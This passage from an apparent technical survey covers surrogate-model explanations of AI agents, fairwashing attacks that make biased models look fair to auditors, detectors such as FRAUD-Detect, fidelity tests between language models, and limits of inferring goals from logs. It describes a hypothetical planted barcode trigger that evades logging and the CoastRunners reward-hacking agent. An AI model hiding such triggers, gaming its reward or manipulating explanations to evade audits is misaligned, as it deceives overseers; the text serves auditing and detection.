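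One of the opaque models was a random forest that used census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Among the people who would receive the explanation, the forest's predictions had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The chosen rule list agreed with the forest for 90.8 percent of these people, but its gap was only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the forest and the least important in the rule list. With a model that predicted reoffending, the gap fell from 17 to 8 points, but fidelity was only 74.8 percent, low enough to make a careful auditor suspicious.

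LaundryML can also explain a decision to one person who complains. It searches for rules that give this person the same answer as the model and treat the groups equally among similar people. At the highest setting of *β*, it found rules with no gap between the groups for every woman in the test whom the income model had turned down.

Part of the effect is arithmetic. A surrogate that gives everyone the same answer has no gap between groups, and it has high fidelity when that answer dominates the agent's decisions, as with the surrogate that always predicts "continue".

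In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues repeated the attack on four data sets, with four types of opaque model and three types of surrogate. They looked for logistic regression surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the model they explained. These surrogates still had a fidelity above 92 percent for income, 96 percent for bank marketing, 81 percent for reoffending and 90 percent for credit defaults. The credit result is less impressive because the models' unfairness there was at most about 4 points to begin with.

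Testing such a surrogate on people it was not designed for usually didn't expose it, because its fidelity and unfairness were about the same for them. An update to the company's model doesn't reliably expose it either. A surrogate built to make a neural network look fairer than it was had a fidelity of 95 percent to that network, and between 93 and 95 percent to three other models trained on the same data. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that fidelity and changes in it can be misleading measures of an explanation's quality.

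One suggested test is to calculate the range of unfairness among all surrogates with a given fidelity. If every faithful surrogate is about as unfair as the model, a company has little room to manipulate the explanation. The range was wide for the income data and narrower for the reoffending data. For an agent, an investigator could similarly look for the faithful surrogates that use a worrying feature most and least.

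### Hiding a rule deep in a tree

A surrogate can also mislead people even when all its rules are right. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins and never lends to ogres. A decision tree can represent this policy correctly by splitting first on species and then on salary, or in the reverse order. Readers tend to treat the top split as the most important, so the bank would prefer salary there.

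The bank can arrange this by choosing the sample on which the auditor trains the tree. Let *P* be the share of creatures who get a loan and *p* the share who have the favourable value of some feature, such as a high salary. If the features are independent, the impurity left after splitting on that feature is 2*P*(1 − *P*/*p*). The rarer the favourable value, the lower this impurity, and CART puts the feature with the lowest remaining impurity at the top. Suppose that in a sample of ten creatures, six are elves, five are high earners and three get a loan. The remaining impurity is 0.24 for salary and 0.30 for species, so the tree splits on salary first. Adding more elves to the sample makes species an even worse first split, and in a bank with more criteria it can push species further down the tree.

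The problem is worse if the auditor limits the tree's size. Suppose 90 percent of the sample are elves and half of each species earn a high salary. A tree limited to one split uses salary and predicts a loan for every high earner. It is wrong only about high-earning ogres, who make up 5 percent of the sample. The surrogate therefore has 95 percent fidelity but does not use species, even though the bank refuses every ogre.

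Auditors can prevent some of this by choosing the sample themselves, but even with a balanced sample, the tree can understate the role of species. In another version of the example, the bank lends to all high earners, no low earners, and only the elves in the middle group. Wilhelm and Zweig prove that, with equal numbers of elves and ogres, up to half of all creatures can be in the middle group before species reaches the top of the tree. At that point, the bank refuses half of all ogres because of their species.

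The proofs cover only simple rules and independent features. The trick also does not work against an auditor who counts how many members of each group get a loan, because the counts immediately expose a bank that never lends to ogres. Still, a feature's depth in a tree is a poor guide to its importance, and limiting a tree's depth to keep it readable can remove the rule that matters most.

### Detecting a manipulated surrogate

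A surrogate that makes an unfair model look fair has to make different errors for different groups. To shrink the gap between the groups, it must predict refusals for some members of the favoured group whom the model approved, or approvals for some members of the other group whom the model refused. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) uses these differences in a test called FRAUD-Detect. For each group, the test calculates how often the surrogate predicts approval when the model approved and when the model refused. It raises an alarm if the divergence between the two groups' rates exceeds a threshold.

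The test needs only the logged decisions and the ability to run the surrogate. When the surrogate for a random forest on the reoffending data was a decision tree, manipulating the tree to halve its gap roughly quadrupled the divergence.

No test of this kind can be perfect, because even a surrogate built in good faith usually understates the model's unfairness. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. In both groups, the surrogate predicts approval for 90 percent of the people the model approved and 10 percent of those it refused. Its approval rates are then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, although the surrogate has the same error rates for both groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that some shrinkage of this kind is unavoidable when the model is unfair and the surrogate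 is imperfect.

The choice of threshold is therefore crucial. The detector was tested against a company that knows about it and tries to stay below the threshold. For a model that predicts reoffending and had a gap of 21.4 points, a threshold of 0.2 still let the company find a faithful surrogate with no gap and escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could achieve was 10.7 points. But a low threshold will also catch honest surrogates, and Balagopalan and colleagues found that their fidelity can differ between groups by more than 10 points. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also describes large differences between groups as a possible sign of fairwashing, and says that nobody can eliminate the practice completely.

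A company can also manipulate the model instead of the surrogate. In 2019, Slack and colleagues published an attack that alters a discriminatory model so that SHAP or LIME rates the discriminatory feature as unimportant. The altered model can keep discriminating on realistic inputs, such as logged states, while giving unbiased outputs on the unrealistic combinations that these methods create when they fill in states. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack and proposes a quality score, AXE, that always rated the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. Lin and colleagues point out that conditional removal also protects against the attack because it uses only realistic combinations.

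A surrogate trained only on a log of real decisions is immune to this attack, since the log contains none of the model's outputs for artificial inputs. It is still vulnerable to a doctored log. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes several ways to alter audit data so that a model appears to meet a fairness standard, and statistical tests to detect them.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) instead compares the company's answers with a second source of information about its decisions, which may contain errors. On the census data, this comparison detected randomly changed answers 80 percent of the time and shifted scores 57 percent of the time. An auditor can also collect the decisions from the people who received them, so that the company never handles the log. Shamsabadi and colleagues designed their test for this scenario.

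## Checking whether the reasons hold for the agent

A surrogate built in good faith can give the wrong reasons, just as a manipulated one can, because it can match the agent's decisions without reaching them the same way. How well an investigator can check the reasons depends on their access to the agent. If they have only a log of its decisions, they can check the reasons only indirectly. They can check directly if they can query the agent, and if they control its inputs, they can build the check into the log.

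### Refitting the surrogate

The easiest check is to retrain the surrogate and see whether its attributions change. The investigator can vary the random seed, the training episodes and the type of model, preferably one at a time.

Some of the variation may come from the attribution method. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, estimates Shapley values by sampling, so it can give different values for the same model and record. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran it five times on a neural network trained on credit data. With randomly chosen reference records, the leading feature differed between two runs in 43 percent of comparisons. On two other data sets, it almost always stayed the same. Interventional TreeSHAP doesn't vary between runs if the reference records stay fixed, because it computes the values exactly.

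The records to be explained should stay fixed too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models with different seeds and looked for pairs of features whose order of importance was unstable. It found that 37 percent of pairs were unstable when the training and test data also changed with each seed, and 23 percent when the data stayed the same.

The investigator can refit the surrogate on random subsets of whole episodes to see how much the attributions depend on which episodes are in the log. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* did something similar with its simulation of segregation, which it ran five times at each of 200 settings. It retrained the surrogate 100 times, each time on all five runs from 126 of the settings, and took 1.96 standard deviations on either side of each importance score as a 95 percent interval.

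### Comparing two rankings

Two surrogates rarely give identical attributions, so the investigator needs a measure of how well they agree. Most studies compare how the models rank the features. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of feature pairs that the models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1.

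The simulation study also uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. In its usual form, it starts from

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{r_j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

where *r_j* is the size of the first model's attribution for the feature that the second model ranks in place *j*. Dividing by the DCG of the first model's own order gives a score of at most 1. Suppose the first model gives three features attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

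| Second model's order | Spearman | Kendall | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | 0.81 |

An NDCG of 0.91 is weak evidence that the two models agree, because they disagree about the most important feature and a random order would score 0.90 on average. Anyone who reports NDCG should therefore give the score for random orders next to it. NDCG also ignores signs, so two models can score 1 even if a feature makes stopping more likely in one and less likely in the other.

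Correlations over a full ranking can also understate how well rankings agree on the important features. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) ranked 47 features with 20 different seeds. The rankings from a linear model had an average Spearman correlation of 0.92, while those from tree ensembles had 0.76 to 0.79. The ensembles scored lower because many features had almost no influence, so their order was mostly noise. Comparing the top few features separately is therefore worthwhile.

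Changing the type of model affected those top features more. The study measured the overlap between two models' top five features by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. The overlap averaged 0.44 across 15 pairs of models, or about three shared features out of five. The lowest was 0.11, or one shared feature.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compares the attributions of models with matching predictions on 24 data sets. In 35.4 percent of the 93,510 comparisons, the Spearman correlation between the two models' attributions was below 0.5. Tree models' attributions mostly agreed with each other but much less with those of linear models. One reason is that a linear model's attribution for a feature is just the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, while a tree's can also depend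 on other features. For example, a tree can give a heavy load a larger attribution when the floor is wet.

An investigator should refit the surrogate with different seeds and different types of model, and compare only surrogates with similar fidelity. If a linear model can't reproduce a robot's behaviour on wet floors, its disagreement with a decision tree that can is no reason to doubt the tree.

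### Stable but wrong

The warehouse robot's forest can give similar attributions from refit to refit and still misstate the robot's reasons. Suppose it has 100 trees, each equally likely to split on the obstacle or the light. If a share *p* of the trees use the obstacle, the interventional values for a stop are 0.5*p* for the obstacle and 0.5(1 − *p*) for the light. In most refits *p* will be between 0.4 and 0.6, so both values will be between 0.2 and 0.3. With 1,000 trees they would vary even less. But the robot's own values are 0.5 for the obstacle and 0 for the light.

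Refitting a single tree repeatedly would reveal the problem, because about half of the refits would give 0.5 for the obstacle and 0 for the light, and the rest would give the reverse. It is therefore worth refitting some single trees even when the explanation comes from a forest. Averaging over several models has the same drawback as a large forest. In the simulations from *The Attribution Impossibility*, a consensus of about 25 models had very stable attributions, but for the robot such a consensus would converge to 0.25 for each feature.

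More data wouldn't help either when two features always occur together, because even an endless log would not separate the obstacle tree from the light tree. Thackshanaramana B argues that tree models with matching predictions converge on the same attributions as the data grow, but that doesn't hold in this case.

The simulation study's conclusions about agreement between different types of surrogate are more optimistic. Among the 16 surrogates it compared, those with similar predictions also tended to have similar attributions, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.92 depending on the measures used. According to the study, diverse surrogates that agree closely on both are very unlikely to share the same artefact. That is reasonable for artefacts caused by the quirks of one algorithm, but not for those caused by gaps in the log, which all the surrogates share.

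Stability also has to be reported separately from fidelity, because a poor surrogate can have very stable coefficients. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) fit a linear surrogate to a model's output and give one score for how well it fits and another for how much its coefficients change when they resample the data. They also prove that a feature can have a large average Shapley value and a coefficient of zero. Temperature could be such a feature if a robot slowed down in both extreme cold and extreme heat, because the two effects would cancel out in a linear fit.

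A more informative check is to leave out one feature at a time, refit the surrogate, and measure its fidelity. A surrogate for the robot still matches every record when either the light or the obstacle is left out, but its fidelity drops to 50 percent when both are. The log therefore shows that at least one of the two features, or something correlated with them, matters to the robot's decisions, but it doesn't show which.

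### Records where related features come apart

The most useful records in a log are often the exceptions, where only one of two features that usually occur together is present. In the log with the faulty light, the robot stopped in all ten records that have an obstacle without the light, and in none of the ten that have the light without an obstacle. This is direct evidence that it responds to the obstacle.

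Even if the ten records are independent, the 95 percent upper bound on how often the robot fails to stop for an unlit obstacle is still 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. If all ten come from one shift when the bulb had failed, they count as little more than one observation. The investigator should also ask why the exceptions occurred. If the bulb failed only when the battery was low, the robot may have stopped because of the low battery.

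When there are many features, the investigator can search for pairs of records that differ in one feature and nearly match on the rest. They should also report which combinations of features never occur. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, too many to list, but only 190 pairs, each with four combinations. A table of these 760 counts would show that no record in the robot's original log has an obstacle without the light. Combinations of three or more features can still be missing even when every combination of two occurs.

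It also helps to report how many of the filled-in states behind an interventional attribution occur in the log. For the robot, when one feature is known, half of these states are missing from the log. Readers can then see that the attribution depends heavily on the surrogate's predictions for states that aren't in the log.

### Changing one feature at a time

An investigator who can query the agent can test whether the surrogate's reasons hold for it. They take a recorded state, change one feature, submit the altered state to the agent, and compare the agent's action with the surrogate's prediction.

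Two queries are enough for the robot. It drives on when the light is on and no obstacle is near, and stops when there is an obstacle but no light. The forest's vote is tied in both cases, so it can't confidently predict either action. The two answers also provide the values missing from the robot's interventional calculation, so the investigator can compute its attributions of 0.5 and 0 without a surrogate.

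Real agents have too many features to try every combination. Even changing each of 30 yes-or-no features once in 200 records takes 6,000 queries. If queries are limited, the best are those on which equally faithful surrogates disagree. The obstacle tree and the light tree make different predictions for an obstacle without a light, so a single query rules out one of them.

Most single changes will probably not affect the agent's action, so the investigator should calculate a separate score for those that do, as with rare actions.

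Changing one feature at a time can also miss causes that are each enough to produce the same decision. Suppose a different robot stops if there is an obstacle or a warning light. When both are present, the robot drives on only if both are removed, so an investigator who removes one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Related features are therefore worth testing in pairs.

Some changes to an input produce combinations that could never occur, such as an obstacle one metre away with a distance reading of ten metres. The agent's response to such an input is weak evidence about its normal behaviour. If the agent's choices are partly random, the investigator has to repeat each query, or compare probabilities if the agent provides them.

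### When one language model explains another

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran a large test of this kind on language models. They asked when a model with public weights can explain one that outsiders can only query, and compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The surrogates were other language models answering the same questions, and had not been trained on the target's decisions.

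They mainly used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a data set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each question *x*, they calculated the log-odds of the answer "true", then removed one sentence *i* of the prompt at a time and calculated the change:

$$\ell(x)=\ln\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\qquad\qquad \Delta\ell_i=\ell(x)-\ell(x\text{ without }i)$$

If a model gives "true" a probability of 90 percent, the log-odds are about 2.2. If removing a sentence lowers the probability to 60 percent, the log-odds fall to about 0.4, and the sentence's attribution is 1.8. Each sentence is removed only from the full prompt, so these attributions are not Shapley values.

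The study defines four levels of fidelity:

- Prediction fidelity measures how well the two models' log-odds agree.
- Attribution fidelity measures how well their attributions agree.
- Mechanistic fidelity measures how well their internal measurements agree, such as how strongly removing a sentence changes the activity in the last layer.
- Cross-level fidelity measures how well the surrogate's internal measurements predict the target's attributions.

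Each score is a squared correlation between 0 and 1, so "prediction fidelity" here is not the share of matching decisions. The first two levels require only the answer probabilities, the third requires the weights of both models, and the fourth requires the surrogate's weights.

Across the 55 pairs of models, median prediction fidelity on BoolQ was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Every pair agreed better on predictions than on attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences gave medians of 0.719 and 0.168. Models that gave similar answers therefore often relied on different parts of the text, and this mismatch was greater for individual words than for sentences.

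Similar internals did not guarantee similar reasons. Attention, which measures how much a model draws on each part of its input, was very similar across the models with public weights, with a median agreement of 0.904. But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions, with a median of 0.002.

### Noise floor and ceiling

Interpreting a score of 0.451 requires knowing what scores chance agreement and perfect agreement would give. Chlenski and colleagues estimated the chance score by shuffling one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in the prompt, in cases where the two models had given the same pair of answers. The shuffled attributions contain no information about what a particular sentence means, but their median score was still 0.175. This agreement came from the question itself, since removing the question moves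 any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage, the chance score was only 0.017 and the actual score was 0.404, so the models did share some of their reasons.

Hosted models don't always give the same probabilities twice, which limits how well any surrogate can match them. To measure this ceiling, the researchers ran every model five times. The lowest ceiling for any pair was 0.913. Correcting for the ceiling raised the median attribution fidelity only from 0.451 to 0.455, so random variation explains almost none of the disagreement.

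### Holding the correct answer fixed

Part of the gap between predictions and attributions comes from pooling all the questions. Most of the models give high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low ones when it is "false". This produces two clusters, and the log-odds of any two competent models will correlate well because their clusters line up. Attributions are differences between log-odds, so most of this effect cancels out. The table shows the results when all the questions being compared have the same correct answer.

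| BoolQ questions, sentences removed | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap shrinks or disappears among rows with the same answer, and it reverses when both models are right. In those rows the models agree on every answer, so the reversal means that they differ in how confident they are, not that they agree more on reasons than on answers. Squared correlations also tend to fall when the values being compared vary less.

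The overall prediction score is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Pairs of models that ranked high on prediction fidelity also ranked high on attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### Where the surrogate's reasons were right

An average of 0.451 could mean that a surrogate is mediocre on every question or good on some and bad on others. Chlenski and colleagues examined this with Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate and GPT-4o as the target. For each question, they measured "support", or how strongly the single most helpful sentence in the passage favours the surrogate's answer. Calculating support does not require the target.

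In the third of questions with the highest support, the sentence that most influenced Qwen, the surrogate, also most influenced GPT-4o 82 percent of the time. In the other questions, the two matched 47 percent of the time. On the high-support questions, guessing would have found GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29 percent of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have found it 63 percent of the time. The results were similar for five other hosted models and with a smaller Llama model as the surrogate.

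The surrogate's confidence in its answer could not be used in place of support, because a model can be very confident without relying on any one sentence. When the researchers ranked questions by Qwen's confidence, the typical match was 57 percent in the top third and 61 percent in the rest.

The method worked much less well for "false" answers, which often depend on something the passage leaves out. It also explained a target's mistakes only when the surrogate made the same ones. On high-support questions, Qwen and a target shared a top sentence in 66 to 80 percent of cases where they gave the same wrong answer, but in only 40 to 49 percent of cases where the target was wrong and Qwen was right. This is a serious limitation for accident investigators, who mostly want to explain mistakes.

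Agreement also depended on what the researchers changed. In another experiment, on a different reading task, they rewrote the models' instructions. Across all pairs, average prediction fidelity under the new instructions was 0.480, but agreement between the resulting shifts in log-odds was only 0.092. A surrogate that predicts the effect of removing a sentence may therefore fail to predict the effect of new instructions.

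### What carries over to a fitted forest

These scores don't carry over to a surrogate forest, whose attribution agreement could be better or worse than 0.451. The forest learns directly from the agent's decisions, which should help it match them, whereas Qwen never learned from GPT-4o's answers in this study. But the forest may share nothing else with the agent, while two language models have similar architectures and training texts. The 82 percent is specific to sentences in BoolQ passages, so there is no reason to expect it from a forest that explains a robot.

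The testing method carries over to a black-box agent. An investigator with query access can measure attribution agreement between the agent and the forest on the same changed inputs, then compare it with a floor obtained by shuffling and a ceiling obtained from repeated queries. They can also calculate agreement separately for each action, so that easy differences between stopping and driving don't inflate the score. If the agent returns only actions and no probabilities, the comparison is cruder, because the investigator can see only whether each change altered the action.

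Given the finding about support, the investigator could also calculate how far the forest's vote for each decision falls when one feature changes, then use queries to check whether the forest is more reliable when the fall is large. For the robot's stops, removing either feature lowers the vote from 1 to 0.5, so both would have the same support although only the obstacle matters. Investigators therefore need to test whether a large fall indicates reliability for each agent before relying on it.

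### Randomising inputs during deployment

An operator who controls the agent's inputs can randomise some of them while recording the log. Suppose the operator sets the robot's warning light by coin toss in 200 of 1,000 decisions, and an obstacle is present in half of those 200. On average, this gives 50 records of each combination of obstacle and light. The robot stops in half of the randomised records with the light on and half of those with it off, so the light has no effect. In the original log, the robot stopped in every record with the light on and in none with it off. A surrogate that used only the light would be wrong in 100 of the 1,000 records in the new log.

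The operator has to choose carefully what to randomise. Turning the light on when the way is clear can at worst cause an unnecessary stop. Turning it off in front of an obstacle could cause a crash if the robot relies on the light, so the operator should run that half of the experiment in a simulator. The log should record which inputs were randomised and with what probabilities.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used randomisation to study shopping agents built on three language models. In a mock online shop, each agent saw eight products in two rows of four and chose one. The researchers shuffled the positions, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product.

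These influences would have been harder to separate in a log from a real shop, because sponsored products often get the best positions and popular products have more reviews. With random assignment, neither the position nor the label depends on how good the product is.

The researchers then fitted a conditional logit model, which is itself a readable surrogate. It gives each product a score *U*, the sum of the effects of its position, labels, price and other features, and turns the scores into probabilities:

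$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}}$$

If an agent chooses a product with probability *p* and a change adds *β* to the product's score, the new probability is *pe^β*/(1 − *p* + *pe^β*). The table applies this to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time. The first row follows from the published coefficients, and Allouah and colleagues report the others directly.

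| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Because the researchers assigned labels and positions at random, these figures estimate causal effects, not just correlations. But they are averages, and the formula assumes that the effects add up within each score. They can't show why an agent chose one particular stapler, or what computation inside the model favours the top row.

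Randomising some inputs also leaves the others untested. In a separate experiment, a language model rewrote one product's description, and nothing else changed except the products' positions. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. The logit model has no separate feature for a description's wording, so its coefficients would not have revealed this influence.

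The results also apply only to the version tested. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. An operator who relies on a randomised log therefore needs to repeat the experiment after every update.

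## What a log of decisions does not contain

Randomising some inputs makes a log more informative, but each record still holds only a state and an action. The log omits the agent's confidence, its goal and how it chose the action, as well as any behaviour that didn't occur during logging. More records would fill some of these gaps, but never all of them.

### How confident the agent was

Suppose the warehouse robot always takes the action to which its network gives the higher probability. In one state, the network gives "stop" 0.51 and "drive on" 0.49. In another, it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The log records "stop" for both, and more data wouldn't reveal the difference because the robot would stop every time in both states. The difference matters after a near miss, since a speck of dirt on a sensor could change the first decision but would hardly affect the second.

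The forest's vote share measures how much the trees agree, so it can't replace a measure of how close the robot was to a different decision. If the robot stopped in every similar record, all the trees vote "stop", even when the robot was close to driving on. Conversely, the forest's vote is tied for an obstacle without a light, although the robot is certain to stop.

If the agent samples its actions from its probabilities, an investigator can estimate its confidence from how often it takes each action in a given state. An agent with a stopping probability of 0.51 in some state will stop in about 51 percent of the records of that state. But it takes roughly 10,000 such records to tell 51 percent from 50, and few logs repeat a state that often. The investigator has to pool similar states and assume that the agent treats them alike.

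Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows what such frequencies can reveal. Suppose the probability *π* of each action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its action value *Q*, a common assumption known as the softmax rule. Then for any two actions *a* and *b*,

$$\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\ln\pi(b\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)$$

The gap in value between stopping and driving on is about 0.04 in the robot's first state and 4.6 in its second. The frequencies give only these gaps, so in either state both actions could be very good or both very bad.

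### Behaviour that rarely occurs

Suppose the robot drops its load whenever it sees a certain barcode, which appears in one input in 100,000. The probability that a log of 10,000 independent records contains no example is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90 percent. A surrogate that misses this behaviour but matches the robot on every other input still has a fidelity of 99.999 percent.

More data helps here, but the surrogate needs a lot of it. By the rule of three, a log needs about 300,000 records to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one example, and one example is not enough to explain the behaviour. About a third of the forest's trees won't have that record in their random samples. The other trees can separate it from the other records by anything unusual about that moment, such as the hour or the weight of the load. To single out the barcode, the surrogate needs several examples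 that have little else in common, which could take a million records or more.

Logging for longer won't help if the trigger never occurs in normal use. Someone who planted the barcode response would choose a barcode that no warehouse uses. Query access helps an investigator who already suspects barcodes, but there are too many combinations of features to search blindly.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

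Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, in the form of a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. Ng and Russell posed the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified "degeneracy" as a key difficulty, meaning that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one of them, since it makes every policy optimal. They suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives most clearly. This produces a single answer, but that answer depends on the selection rule as much as on the behaviour.

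Kang sets out how much ambiguity remains for an agent that follows the softmax rule and takes later rewards into account. Two reward functions *r* and *r̃* lead to the same policy exactly when

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\beta\,\mathbb E\,[\Phi(s')]$$

Here *s′* is the next state, and *β* is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Φ can be any bounded function of the state. It does not affect behaviour because the formula adds back at the next step whatever it subtracts at this one. Over a long run, only the Φ of the starting state is left, which no action can change.

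Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a loading bay and nothing otherwise, *β* is 0.9, and each move covers one metre. Let Φ be the distance to the bay in metres. Three metres away, the altered reward is 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 for driving forward, 0.3 for waiting and −0.6 for backing away. A robot with the original reward is rewarded only for arriving, while one with the altered reward is rewarded for driving towards the bay. They behave identically, and Kang notes that no amount of data can distinguish such rewards. If the wheels began to slip and both robots could work out their best response, the first would look for another route, while the second might stay where it was and spin its wheels for a reward of 1.2 a step.

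An agent that always takes its best action reveals even less, because its log doesn't contain the gaps between action values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise how ambiguous the reward remains for optimal agents and for two kinds that randomise. They point out that this ambiguity does little harm when imitating the agent, since any reward that helps to reproduce its behaviour will do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) accepts this limit and looks for rewards that approximately preserve the players' behaviour, which isn't enough for someone who wants to know an agent's motives.

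Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for agents that randomise in this way, one can resolve the ambiguity by observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Logs from two warehouses with different layouts could therefore be more useful than a far longer log from one, which would leave the ambiguity in place. But the robot must have adapted fully to both warehouses. If its maker trained it in one and moved it to the other, its mistakes in the second would look like preferences.

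An investigator can also recover the agent's rewards by using facts from outside the log. If they know the reward for one action in every state, and how actions lead to new states, the choice probabilities determine all the other rewards. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the known quantity was the cost of a new engine. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) applies this idea in a procedure that starts with an ordinary classifier trained to predict the actions. A surrogate forest could serve as that classifier if its probabilities were accurate, but the known reward would still have to come from outside the log.

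### When the agent may not be rational

These results assume a particular way of turning goals into actions. Skalse and Abate warn that such assumptions are never quite true of people, and cite experiments in which wrong ones led to large errors in the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what is left without them. They split a policy into a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward into actions, and prove that any reward fits any policy if one chooses the planner to match. At least three explanations therefore fit a robot that stops for obstacles:

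- It has no goal, and its planner follows a fixed rule.
- It gets a reward for stopping at obstacles, and its planner picks the best immediate action.
- It gets a penalty for stopping at obstacles, and its planner picks the worst immediate action.

Even someone who knew the policy perfectly couldn't tell which of the three explanations is true, and preferring simple explanations wouldn't help. A short program can build each one from the policy, so none is much more complex than the simplest possible explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no complexity, so there is always another explanation of the same policy that has the opposite goal and is about as simple as the true one.

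Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complex than these three, but this is a conjecture based on how intricate human biases are. It may well be false for an agent with a short reward function and a standard planning algorithm. Even then, the true explanation would at best be as simple as the other three, so simplicity still couldn't single it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to bring assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, as people do when they judge each other. For an AI agent, the developer's record of the training reward is a better place to start. They mention an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that crashed around in circles without finishing the course, because a bug let it score highly that way. The circling makes sense to an observer who knows that the score was the reward, but not to one who assumes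 that the agent wanted to win the race. However, training on a reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue it in new situations, so the record isn't proof of the agent's goal.

### Habit or planning

Suppose a robot turns left whenever aisle 4 is blocked. Its log entry is "aisle 4 blocked, turned left" whether its network stored the left turn as a habit during training or compares the possible routes each time and chooses the shortest. Saulières covers agents of both kinds. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action during training and can then take the action with the highest estimate. In some other systems, a planner puts together a sequence of steps and a separate learned policy carries out each one.

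A decision tree is a set of stored rules, so it makes every agent look as if it follows stored rules. If the robot instead plans its route, the rule "if aisle 4 is blocked, turn left" holds only as long as left is the shorter way.

Records made just after the consequences of an action have changed can help distinguish a robot that plans from one that follows a fixed habit, but more records from the same warehouse won't. If the robot's map shows a new dead end on the left, a planner should turn right at once, while a robot with a fixed habit would turn left until someone retrained it. But a robot that turns right may only have learned a habit for maps of that kind. Response times, if the log has them, are also weak evidence, because many networks do the same amount of computation for every decision. To find out whether the network searches through possible routes, someone has to examine its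 internal activity.

A log of decisions does not record which concepts the agent used to make them. A surrogate can predict a driving agent's braking accurately from the time left before a collision, even if the agent's network never calculates that time.

### "Paramorphic" models of clinicians

Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier with human experts. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gave people profiles of test scores and other information, recorded their judgements, and fitted a weighted sum of that information to the judgements. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The formula's predictions correlated 0.95 with one judge's ratings and 0.83 with the other's. When the judges rated the same profiles again some days later, their new ratings correlated 0.88 and 0.84 with their first ones, so the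 formula predicted each judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own earlier ratings did.

Hoffman warned that a model could predict a judge's ratings perfectly without revealing the mental process behind them. If the ratings equal *X* + *Y*, they also equal the square root of *X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY* (as long as the sum isn't negative), and we can't tell from the ratings which calculation the judge performs. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula describes each mineral correctly but leaves out its structure. Hoffman thought a model could still be scientifically useful without resembling the person's mental process.

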